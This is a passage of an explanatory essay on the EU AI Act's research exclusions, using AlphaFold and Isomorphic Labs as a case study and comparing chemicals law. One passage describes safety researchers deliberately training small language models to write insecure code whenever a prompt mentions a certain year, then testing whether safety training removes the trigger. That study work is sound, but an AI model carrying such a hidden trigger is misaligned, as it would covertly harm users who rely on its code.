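# Research exclusions in AI law and the companies that turn research models into products

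## What the EU's two research exclusions say

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as large language models. Fines can reach €35 million for a banned practice and €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules.

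The Act does not apply to AI that someone builds and uses solely for scientific research (Article 2(6), the scientific-use exclusion). It also does not apply to research, testing and development work on AI before the result reaches the market or its first user (Article 2(8), the development exclusion). Neither paragraph mentions universities, and companies can rely on both. Company research models often become products, so it matters what each exclusion covers and when it stops applying.

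### When the Act's duties begin

The Act is one of the EU's product-safety laws, which also govern machinery and medical devices. These laws leave manufacturers largely free while they develop a product, and the duties start when they release the finished product. Article 2(1) follows this pattern. It applies mainly to the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. A provider in California with customers in Europe has the same duties as one in Paris.

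Placing something on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Payment is not required, so a free download can count. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, treats an activity as commercial when it takes place in a business-related context. It leaves the rest to case-by-case judgement, based on how regular the supplies are, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit bodies can therefore qualify, while a hobbyist who occasionally gives something away does not. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue for a broader reading of "commercial", because many high-risk uses are in public administration and a narrow reading would let public bodies escape rules that lawmakers plainly meant to apply to them too.

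Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either to the organisation that will use it (the "deployer") or for the provider's own use. Lawyers disagree about how far "own use" applies when a company keeps a model in-house.

The rules that apply depend on whether the company supplies an AI model or an AI system. A model is the trained network itself, in practice a file of numbers. It becomes part of a system once someone adds parts that let people or other software use it, such as a chat window. Wernick and Meding warn researchers that a demo on a website may already be a system. The high-risk rules apply to systems. The chapter on models covers only general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk is possible when training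 takes more than 10^25 operations. The only starting event for a general-purpose model is being placed on the market, because Article 2(1) does not mention putting such models into service.

A company that trains software to rank job applicants, for example, has no duties as a provider while its engineers test the program on old applications in the office. When it sells the program to its first client, it places a high-risk system on the market and takes on the full set of duties: a risk-management system, records of how it chose and cleaned its data, technical documentation, and standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

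Wernick and Meding reject the argument that product law concerns only finished products, so the Act never covered research, which yields papers and prototypes. They reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights, and that an AI system may keep changing after deployment, so nobody can say when it is finished. The second reply seems weaker, because the Act's duties depend on supply, and a supply has a date whether or not the product is finished. But that dependence on supply also defeats the argument they reject, since a lab can supply an unfinished prototype to others.

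### The scientific-use exclusion, phrase by phrase

Article 2(6) begins with "AI systems or AI models, including their output", so the exclusion applies to a system or model and whatever it produces. The mention of output matters because Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to companies outside the EU when people inside the EU use their systems' output. A lab in Boston can therefore send a European colleague predictions from a purely scientific system without coming under the Act through that clause.

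To qualify, an AI system or model must be "specifically developed and put into service" for research. Both conditions are required. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of legal commentary, interprets "specifically" as made only for research. On this reading, a model that a company trained for general use and later gave to its scientists would not qualify. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, supports this interpretation by saying that any other AI system that people may use for research stays under the Act. An ordinary chatbot, for example, is still covered when a chemist uses it to plan experiments.

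The same phrase covers putting into service but does not mention placing on the market. Wernick and Meding conclude that the exclusion protects in-house scientific use and direct supply to a research partner, but not publishing a system. The wording also fits AI models on their own poorly, because the Act defines putting into service only for systems. On a strict reading, nobody could put a model into service, and the words "or AI models" would have no effect. The drafters more likely meant "put to use" in the ordinary sense.

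The final phrase is "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and the Act defines none of its terms. "Sole" rules out mixed purposes, but how strictly it does so is the hardest dispute about the paragraph. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, again without a definition. Kostov (2026) observes that critics usually criticize research exemptions as too narrow, and finds it remarkable that even a full exclusion can draw the same criticism, because it covers only work done solely for science.

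Some company work clearly fits the exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo's example is a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies, in order to learn how brain, body and surroundings together drive an animal's behaviour. Although a company helped build it, the model has the same kind of scientific purpose as university zoology research.

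### The development exclusion, phrase by phrase

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models". The work has to be research on AI. Research that only uses AI to study something else, as in the fruit-fly case, falls under Article 2(6), if at all. Article 2(8) applies whether the researcher hopes to sell the result or publish it, and recital 25 expressly includes product-oriented research. This is the exclusion that most company laboratories will usually rely on.

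The exclusion applies until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo divides the work before that point into experiments with designs and datasets, the main training run, and later rounds of fine-tuning and safety training, and thinks it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of them. The word "any" in the exclusion is a fairly good reason to think it does.

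Recital 25 makes clear that the provider must comply once the product is on the market. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether somebody must then check a trained model back to its origin, and answer that this would be practically impossible. Wernick and Meding expect companies to start planning for compliance during development. Careful companies surely do, since they will have to document their design choices and training data, which are hard to reconstruct at launch. If a project ends in a product, the exclusion mostly postpones the paperwork, though a company that abandons the project never has to do it.

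Bizzaro and Napolitano also place the end of the exclusion earlier than the Act does. They say a system loses the exclusion once someone uses it in a real environment with real data. The Act's definition is narrower and requires supply for first use, for the intended purpose. Engineers routinely train and test systems on real data without supplying them to anyone.

Development work must still comply with other EU law, such as data-protection rules. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation and is subject to its own rules.

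### General-purpose models, and two more recitals

A further research exception is in Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models and excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A large language model still in the lab is therefore not yet a general-purpose AI model in law, however general its abilities. This exclusion largely overlaps with Article 2(8). Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg, Meinel and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, note in a footnote that the lawmakers excluded these models a second time "for some reason". The lawmakers may simply have been cautious.

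Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention "AI models" without naming general-purpose ones, and Wernick and Meding take the duplication to mean that general-purpose models have a separate set of exceptions. This looks doubtful, since Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as a kind of AI model and Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act. The question matters because the exception in Article 3(63) always ends when the model is placed on the market, while the text of the scientific-use exclusion sets no such end point.

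The recitals clarify some points and confuse others. They guide how an article is read but cannot override it. Recital 97, which matters more for models that companies use internally, repeats the exception for research and prototyping but adds the words "sole purpose". Wernick and Meding treat it as a special exception for models with systemic risk, and ask how prototyping could be part of a sole research purpose. The sentence could also be read as a loose restatement of Article 3(63), in which case the problem is only careless wording.

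Recital 109 exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the model chapter's duties, whereas Article 2(6) requires both development and use for that purpose. Read literally, the recital would let a company build a general-purpose model for any reason, use it for science, and have none of those duties. Pistillo rejects this reading, citing a long line of cases in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a recital depart from the article it explains. That argument is sound, but "or use" may also simply be meant to reassure scientists who download someone else's model, since people who only use a model never had a provider's duties.

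Pistillo points to another "or" in Article 2(6) itself. The phrase "AI systems or AI models" might mean that a system built purely for science is excluded even when the model inside it is an ordinary general-purpose one. But Algolia's *Article 2*, an undated copy of the text from before the final numbering, has "AI systems and models" in the same place. If drafters introduced the "or" while tidying the language, it is weak support for reading another exclusion into the Act.

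| | Article 2(6), scientific use | Article 2(8), development | Article 3(63), general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What falls outside | The system or model and its output | Research, testing and development work | The model, which does not yet count as general-purpose |
| Condition | Specific development and use for scientific research alone | The work comes before market placement or service | Use in research, development or prototyping before market placement |
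| When it ends | When the sole scientific purpose ends; on Wernick and Meding's reading, also at publication | At market placement or putting into service; never covers real-world testing | At market placement |
| Company or university? | No distinction | No distinction | No distinction |

### How the exclusions got into the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to Wernick and Meding, nobody reviewed how it would affect academic research, and scholars criticised the early drafts for having no research exemptions. Lawmakers added them in the negotiations that followed. The numbering in the copy at Algolia still shows that the two exclusions were inserted, because they appear as paragraphs 5a and 5b, and each number also belongs to an unrelated paragraph. Their substance was close to final by then, as the development exclusion already ended once a system or model was placed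 on the market or put into service, and it already left out real-world testing.

According to Recital 25, the exclusions are meant to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. Freedom of science is a right under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it adequately explains the scientific-use exclusion. It is a less natural reason to exempt a company's product development, where the rationale is industrial. Wernick and Meding see Article 2(8) as a bargain in which commercial providers can experiment relatively freely on condition that the product complies when they bring it to market.

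The articles do not divide research into commercial and non-commercial, although Bizzaro and Napolitano criticise the exemptions for resting on that division, which they consider outdated. Recital 25 separates scientific from product-oriented research by purpose, and the definition of market placement depends on whether the *supply* is commercial. Neither test depends on who employs the researcher. If anything, the critics who worry about companies have the better case on this point. Wernick and Meding, who want more room for academics to publish, also warn that generous readings could weaken companies' obligations. The exclusions also include few safeguards. Recital 25 calls for research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but recitals are not binding.

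### Does the development exclusion change anything?

The best-known critique is a 2025 article, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, by Michèle Finck, who holds the chair in law and artificial intelligence at Tübingen. According to the university's summary, Finck argues that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, that researchers cannot tell when their work falls inside the Act, and that clearer guidance is needed. Finck also questions whether Article 2(8) excludes much, since it covers work done before market entry and the Act's duties don't start until then.

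Pistillo agrees with the structural point but doesn't see it as a problem. On this view, Article 2(8) usefully confirms the limit of the Act's scope by stating what falls outside it, rather than creating an exception. This is a fair reply, though it concedes most of what Finck claims.

Article 2(8) is better explained by the parts of the Act that apply before a system reaches the market. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, and an organisation is a deployer if it uses an AI system under its own authority, as a developer running a prototype arguably does. The bans in Article 5 also apply to the *use* of a forbidden system, not just its sale. Without Article 2(8), a European lab that ran an unreleased workplace emotion-recognition program on recorded video, only to measure how badly it performs, could have to argue over whether it had broken a ban. The exclusion gives that lab an argument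 it would otherwise lack. Its last sentence also singles out real-world testing as one kind of pre-market work that the lawmakers did not want to leave free.

So Article 2(8) does some work at the edges, and Finck is right about the middle. An ordinary company developing an ordinary product would owe little or nothing before launch even if the paragraph did not exist. It follows that repealing Article 2(8) would not by itself bring unreleased models under supervision, and that most real disputes will turn on the two events that end it: whether a company has placed something on the market, and whether it has put something into service. (For the most capable general-purpose models there is a complication, since some of their providers' duties reach back into the training period.)

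### Official guidance and the 2026 amendments

No court has yet interpreted either exclusion, but the European Commission has promised to explain them. In the Digital Omnibus, its late 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the Commission acknowledged that guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) were needed, chiefly because of medical AI. Its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (January 2026) listed the guidance planned for the year and reported requests for more clarity on the research exemptions. In a fuller statement of the same plan, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission named both paragraphs, singled out pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, and promised to prioritise the matter.

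The Commission has since released other items on the programme. It published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Guidelines on transparency followed before August, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. The guidance on research does not seem to have appeared by November 2026. It will probably help drug companies more than AI laboratories, given which industries asked for it, and it will not bind the courts.

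The Omnibus is now law as Regulation 2026/1744. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June 2026 that the Council, where the member states' governments vote, had given its final approval. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so the seller of the applicant-ranking program has longer to prepare. It also added a ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban as taking effect in December 2026.

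Lawmakers also amended Article 2 at the same time, but they left paragraphs 6 and 8 exactly as they were in 2024. The current text of *Article 2* has changes to paragraph 2, on products under other EU safety laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection. It also has a new paragraph 13, which lets the Commission limit some high-risk duties where other product laws already give equal protection.

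## AlphaFold and the requirement of a sole scientific purpose

AlphaFold is a family of AI models that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, built the models to solve a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. The laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, also founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AlphaFold's successors to design drugs for pharmaceutical firms. AlphaFold is therefore both celebrated science and the basis of a business, which makes it a hard case for the scientific-use exclusion.

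The exclusion requires science to be the sole purpose of both development and use. The Act did not yet apply when the early versions of AlphaFold came out, so applying it to them is hypothetical.

### AlphaFold 2 and the first licences

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded structure from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published the method, the code and the trained weights in July 2021. A week later it opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used that database, according to Isomorphic Labs. The licences for the code and the database allowed commercial use from the start, but DeepMind prohibited commercial use of the weights until January 2022.

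AlphaFold 2 easily meets the "specifically developed" condition, since it does one scientific task and little else. It is harder to say whether science was its *sole* purpose. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) recounts that Hassabis founded Isomorphic within Alphabet in 2021, the year DeepMind released the model. If Alphabet was already planning a drug business while DeepMind was training the model, a strict regulator could say the model had two purposes.

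The Act does not explain how to prove a purpose. It defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, but Article 2(6) does not use that term. If regulators borrowed this approach, they would look at published aims, licences and contracts, and would not count a private hope of future profit. This seems the only workable approach, because nearly every company laboratory hopes its science will eventually make money. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) also points out that developers may be unable to tell early on whether their work has commercial potential. AlphaFold 2 had a good claim to a sole scientific purpose in 2021, judging by its documents.

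The public release is a bigger difficulty. Wernick and Meding think that the exclusion does not cover publication, and Pistillo quotes a similar view from Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who wrote in 2023 that a public release probably has purposes besides science. The weights were originally restricted to non-commercial use, which weakens this objection a little, but non-commercial use is not always scientific. A public hospital, for example, can treat patients without any commercial aim. From January 2022, any drug company could use the weights in its own programmes. After that date, AlphaFold 2 would qualify for the exclusion only if a release to the whole world can serve science alone and looking for a new drug counts as scientific research.

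### AlphaFold 3 and the drug contracts

Isomorphic announced its first two contracts on 7 January 2024. According to Isomorphic Labs (2024), Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion more if the work reached agreed milestones. BioSpace's *Lilly, Novartis Sign AI Partnership with Alphabet’s Isomorphic* reported that Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones, plus royalties and some research costs. Isomorphic Labs (2024) put the potential value of the two deals at nearly $3 billion before royalties. Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Isomorphic Labs to collaborate with Novartis and Eli Lilly* quoted a statement in which Hassabis described the technology on offer to Lilly as "the next generation of AlphaFold".

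DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 four months later, in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Outside scientists could use it through a website, AlphaFold Server, but only for non-commercial research, and the terms ruled out research on behalf of companies. The site also offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could use it to test a new drug candidate. DeepMind did not release the code until November 2024, and then only for non-commercial use. It gave the weights only to academics who applied for them.

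The server on its own looks much like a system put into service for science, but the model was developed with the help of Isomorphic, a drug-design company. Isomorphic was already selling work that relied on the new generation of AlphaFold before the scientific paper on AlphaFold 3 appeared. Judging by the documents, then, science was one of two purposes. The non-commercial licence does not change that, because it controls only what other people do with the model, and Article 2(6) also sets a condition on development. The restrictions may even count against a scientific purpose, because they kept rival drug designers from using the model and so probably protected Isomorphic's business as well.

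DeepMind could argue that it built the server, as distinct from the model inside it, purely for research. That argument depends on the "or" in "AI systems or AI models", which is weak support.

### A proprietary successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic presented the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a set of models that predict molecular structures, estimate how tightly a drug will bind to its target, and find places on a protein where a drug could attach. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of the Runs N' Poses benchmark, the protein–drug pairs least like the training data. It published a technical report but did not release the engine, which it describes as "proprietary" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

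Investors have put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic in three rounds, with $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November 2026. The last two rounds came within six months of each other (Taylor, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, 2026). None of the company's drug candidates has yet entered clinical trials. Two days after the latest round, Isomorphic and the American drug maker Merck announced a cancer project. According to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), Merck will supply data, Isomorphic will run its engine on the data and deliver molecular designs, and Merck will then develop, test, manufacture and sell any resulting drug.

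Pistillo accepts only a "sole, exclusive" scientific purpose, and IsoDDE does not come close to that. But IsoDDE may still fall outside the Act because it has not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU. Merck receives designs but not the software, so that deal does not place IsoDDE on the market. Isomorphic uses IsoDDE itself, but its offices are in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts, all outside the EU, and it is hard to see how use there puts anything into service in the EU.

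The remaining clause covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. If a partner's laboratory in Belgium, for example, synthesised and tested a molecule from IsoDDE's list, the design might count as output used in the EU. Isomorphic would then want to rely on the words "including their output" in Article 2(6), but it could do so only if designing drugs for a paying partner counts as scientific research.

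### When development and use have different purposes

Meszaros and colleagues, who work on medical law and research methods at KU Leuven and Stanford, reduce Article 2(6) to two yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the developers made the system solely for scientific research, and whether someone put it into service or placed it on the market solely for that purpose. The second question is more generous than Article 2(6) itself, which does not mention placing a system on the market.

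| Made solely for science? | In service solely for science? | Excluded? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A university analyses cancer images in the laboratory with its own system and diagnoses nobody |
| Yes | No | No | A laboratory sells its research model to clinics |
| No | Yes | Unclear | Developers of a patient-screening system change their minds and use it only for research on medical images |
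| No | No | No | A hospital builds a lung-cancer system and uses it in routine care |

Under its wording, the Act applies even to the unclear combination, because the exclusion requires both conditions and one of them fails. Meszaros and colleagues hesitate because this result seems illogical. The screening system is used only for research, yet it would stay under the Act because of a plan its developers gave up.

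They are firmer about another case that belongs in the same cell. A company develops a system for diagnosing lung cancer, and a university buys it and uses it only for research. They say the exclusion does not apply. It is sensible to treat this case differently because the company has already placed the lung-cancer system on the market, while nobody has ever supplied the abandoned screening system. The company therefore owes the duties of a provider, and a customer's plans cannot remove them. Recital 25 also covers the lung-cancer case almost directly.

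In the hardest example from Meszaros and colleagues, a hospital team starts to build a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of patients' skin. During development, the team decides to continue only for research, and it uses the finished system only for that. Meszaros and colleagues cannot say whether "sole purpose" covers the whole project or only the part after the decision.

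A reasonable test would be what the team did after changing its mind. If it chose new data, retrained the model and tested it against scientific questions, then it did develop the finished system for research, in the ordinary sense of the words. If it completed the diagnostic tool as planned and only kept it away from patients, the phrase "specifically developed" fits poorly. A rule based on the team's first plan would put teams that kept honest early records at a disadvantage to those that wrote nothing down.

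This matters less than the discussion suggests. Before the system's first use, the development exclusion covers the work, except for real-world testing, whatever the team intends. After that, whether the high-risk rules for medical AI apply depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Software meant purely for research on images would not normally be a medical device, so the melanoma system would probably fall outside those rules even if it failed the two-by-two test.

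The opposite change, from science to product, is more common and easier to handle. The model moves to the second row of the table, and the provider must comply from the day it supplies the model. The years of research before that day stay outside the Act. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that turns out to be commercially valuable loses its exclusion retroactively or can never be marketed, but neither follows from the text.

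### Is drug discovery scientific research?

EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, argues in a statement on the Act that the research exclusion covers AI tools for developing medicines, because companies use them only for medical research and development. It also argues that most of these tools would not be high-risk even if the exclusion did not apply.

The main argument covers how companies use the tools but not how the tools were developed. This omission matters for the many drug companies that rely on general language models, because those models remain under the Act even when chemists use them. Some uses also fall outside research. EFPIA's own position paper includes manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs already on sale among the uses of AI over a medicine's life cycle.

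The argument is stronger for a specialised engine like IsoDDE, and recital 25 gives it some support. The recital refers to product-oriented research *regarding AI systems or AI models*, so the relevant product is apparently the AI, even though a medicine designed with it is also a product. Isomorphic is trying to sell medicines and designs for medicines. On this reading, an engine used only to help chemists find molecules could have a purely scientific purpose, even though the molecules are for sale.

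This argument would exempt too much. By the same logic, a car maker's program for designing bumpers would fall outside the Act because the product is a bumper, and the word "scientific" would have almost no effect. The EU's Court of Justice also tends to read exceptions narrowly. Within drug discovery, one could try to distinguish research into how a disease works from the refinement of a particular molecule for sale. That distinction would be harder to apply to Isomorphic than to a traditional laboratory, because Isomorphic uses the same models for both.

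The official position was still open when Pinsent Masons' *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question* reviewed it in August 2025, and the Commission's promised guidance on research has not settled it since. The industry seems less sure than it was. EFPIA's *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025) returned to the subject, and Born2Invest reported that the federation was now asking regulators to clarify the research exemption, including whether companies may run clinical trials with AI products that do not yet carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules.

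### Research as a shield

While the Act was still a draft, Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued in a 2023 paper that lawmakers had misunderstood modern research, in which public and private bodies work together. Colonna argued that this mistake opened the way to regulatory arbitrage, the use of gaps between rules to escape the stricter ones. Either kind of body could then use the exemption as a "shield", according to Aalborg University's abstract for *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023). Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024), in *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, which they edited, summarise the worry that companies with private aims will team up with public institutions to gain an exemption that lawmakers designed for public goods.

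Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, develop the point under the name "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. They mean conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its intent, and pays. The money at stake can be considerable, since the estimates they cite put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems. They imagine companies that:

- relabel commercial work as research and publish nothing useful;
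- use research posts and patents to keep talent and ideas from competitors;
- let data or models from exempt research "leak" into products while managers look away.

They concede that there is little evidence of any of this happening under the Act so far, and use examples from other fields instead. Japan, for instance, killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules.

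A later ruling on whaling supports the other side. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research. The judges assessed whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated scientific aims, not what Japan's motives were. They also held that selling the meat to fund research did not by itself disqualify the programme. A court can therefore test a claim of research against what the researchers actually do, and revenue does not necessarily defeat the claim, although the whaling treaty did not require a "sole" purpose as the AI Act does. But the ruling came nine years after the programme began. Yew and colleagues also discuss the experimental-use defence in American patent law, where defendants who were really pursuing revenue lost.

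Yew and colleagues agree with Colonna that companies should give something in return for the exemption. They quote Colonna's view that it would be "inequitable" for an organisation to invoke the exemption and then keep its results private. If openness were a condition, AlphaFold 2 would pass, AlphaFold 3 would be arguable, and IsoDDE would fail, because its technical report does not let anyone else reproduce the engine.

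This goes too far as a reading of the present law, because Article 2(6) does not mention openness. It would also fit badly with the rest of Article 2(6). If Wernick and Meding are right that publishing a system can end the exclusion, a duty to publish would push researchers towards losing it. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring researchers to publish their findings, such as methods and test results, while leaving the release of the model optional. That would be a fair condition for a public privilege, though it would do little for safety, the purpose of most of the Act's duties.

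Defenders of the exclusion can point to its text, which requires a company to show a scientific purpose at two stages and no other purpose at either. This rules out most commercial work without an openness rule. The exclusion also doesn't depend on who funds the work. Meszaros and colleagues treat public or private status as at most an indication, and say the test is whether the activity is exclusively scientific. Wernick and Meding's *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) notes that commentators accept that a corporate unit such as Google Health can do scientific research. AlphaFold is a strong example, since Hassabis and DeepMind's John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work they did at a company.

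The defenders have the better reading of Article 2(6), but the critics have a good point about enforcement. A company does not have to register its claim or notify anyone before relying on the exclusion, so regulators would usually learn of a doubtful claim only after a launch or a leak. A stricter exclusion would not prevent several of the abuses that Yew and colleagues describe, since no duty in the Act stops a rich company from hiring the best researchers or filing patents. Because selling a model ends the protection, the exclusion is less useful to a company that wants to sell its model than to one that can earn money from a model without ever supplying it, as Isomorphic does with IsoDDE.

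### What AlphaFold would owe without the exclusion

Even if the research exclusion did not cover AlphaFold, the Act would impose very few obligations on it. According to Pinsent Masons, a system is high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside certification under other EU laws, if it is a safety component of such a product, or if it appears on the list in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and policing. A program that predicts protein shapes for laboratory scientists fits none of these categories. EFPIA's fallback argument that such tools are not high-risk therefore looks right for AlphaFold, and for IsoDDE as long as it only proposes molecules that chemists go on to test.

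The chapter on general-purpose models probably does not apply either. AlphaFold 2 performs one task. AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE perform several, but all are within molecular biology, a far narrower scope than the "wide range of distinct tasks" in the Act's definition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models use the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, as a criterion, and AlphaFold can do neither. The transparency rules concern chatbots and artificial media. That leaves a light duty to make sure staff understand the AI they work with, which the Commission proposed to soften in the Digital Omnibus.

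Losing the exclusion would matter more later in drug development, where software begins to affect patients. Pinsent Masons describes companies that use AI to match patients to clinical trials, and others that build "digital twins", virtual patients that simulate how a person would respond to a treatment. If a doctor relied on such a simulation to choose a trial participant's dose, the software could well be a medical device and therefore high-risk. EFPIA's claim that "the majority" of its members' tools are not high-risk allows for such exceptions.

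The Act places few obligations on AlphaFold because the high-risk list does not cover the model's uses, and this would be true whether a university or Alphabet owned it. Annex III has no entry for biological hazards, so a specialised protein model that could help someone design a toxin would not be high-risk on that ground.

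## How EU chemicals, data protection and copyright law treat company research

The AI Act does not define scientific research, so lawyers look to older EU laws, three of which deal with research in companies. Chemicals law limits how much of a substance researchers may use and in what conditions. Under data protection law, the treatment of research depends on how researchers work and what they are trying to achieve, and under copyright law it depends on what kind of organisation they belong to. These laws show where lawmakers have set limits before, but they do not settle what the AI Act means, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets a term in the context of the law that contains it.

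Researchers at AI companies deliberately train small language models to misbehave, for example to write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain year, and then check whether ordinary safety training removes the behavior. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study. As a test case, suppose a company publishes the result of such an experiment and also uses it to improve the training of its next commercial model.

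### Chemicals: small amounts, controlled conditions

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, requires companies to register substances they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. It also lets the EU restrict dangerous substances or require a permit before anyone uses them.

Under REACH, "scientific research and development" means experiments, analysis or chemical research "under controlled conditions" using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo, who proposes REACH as a guide to the AI Act, cites European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) guidance that conditions are controlled if the laboratory takes steps to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as letting only qualified staff handle the substance and collecting the waste. Substances used in amounts below a tonne would not need to be registered anyway, so the main benefit of the category is exemption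 from REACH's restrictions and permit requirements. A laboratory can, for example, experiment with a small amount of a solvent that factories are no longer allowed to use.

REACH has a separate category for "product and process orientated" research, in which a company develops a substance further and tests it in a pilot plant or on a full production line. The company may use as much of the substance as the research needs, with no one-tonne ceiling. It must notify ECHA, stating what the substance is, how much it expects to make and which customers will take part. The exemption from registration lasts five years. ECHA can extend it by up to five more, or by up to ten for substances that are used only to develop medicines or that never reach the market. It can also require that only staff of the company and the named customers handle the substance, and that none of it reaches the public.

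The AI Act has no such rule, and its development exclusion covers product research without any notification, list of partners or time limit. A similar rule for AI might have obliged DeepMind and Isomorphic to name Lilly and Novartis as partners while AlphaFold 3 was still unpublished, and regulators would have known about the model before its launch. The rule would need a threshold, though, because AI laboratories train small models all the time and a notice for each would overwhelm the regulator.

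Pistillo suggests using two tests from the REACH definitions, scale and purpose, to separate scientific from product-oriented AI research, but does not propose a notification rule. Scientific research would be contained, laboratory-scale work that does not aim to improve AI capabilities, products or training methods. Model organisms pass both tests. So does much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. Pistillo's example is a set of models that OpenAI built on a largely outdated design similar to GPT-2's, with most of the internal connections set to zero so that researchers could trace the rest. Pistillo classes reinforcement-learning methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, and ways to get more work out of graphics chips, as product-oriented.

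REACH gives the purpose test less support than Pistillo suggests. ECHA's guidance counts routine quality control as scientific research if it happens at laboratory scale under controlled conditions, so a paint factory's batch checks can qualify even though the factory isn't seeking knowledge for its own sake. Whether work falls within REACH's scientific category seems to depend much less on a company's motives than on how much of the substance it uses and how well it contains it.

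Pistillo acknowledges a more obvious problem with scale, which is that very large projects can still be research. One team at the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva, announced the Higgs boson in a paper with around 3,000 authors, and nobody would call that work product development. Pistillo adds that data protection law sets no limit on the size of a research project, and that future AI may be most useful to science in projects on this scale.

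Computation is the natural measure of an AI project's size, but a cap on it would also limit harm less reliably than a cap on chemical tonnage. A tonne of solvent can poison more people than a gram, so limiting the quantity limits the harm. Training uses computation once, but it produces a file that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost. A little extra training on somebody else's powerful model can produce something more dangerous than a huge model trained from scratch to forecast the weather. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is a rough guide to what a model can do and gives little indication of whether its developers were doing science.

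A requirement for controlled conditions would carry over to AI better than a limit on quantity. Pistillo treats controlled conditions as part of scale, but an experiment's size doesn't determine how well it is contained. For AI, controlled conditions could mean limiting who can access the model, keeping it off the open internet, and securely storing or deleting the weights afterwards. Pistillo suggests that containment may be one reason scientific research gets lighter treatment, since accidents do less damage.

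The company with the misbehaving model would meet the containment test if it kept the model on its own machines. Its plan to use the findings commercially would be a problem only under the purpose test. Pistillo concedes that the boundary of the purpose test is unclear, because general discoveries about AI may well end up in the next generation of products.

### Personal data: method and aim

Research has a broad meaning in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Recital 159, it includes technological development and demonstration, applied research and "privately funded research", so both company laboratories and universities can qualify.

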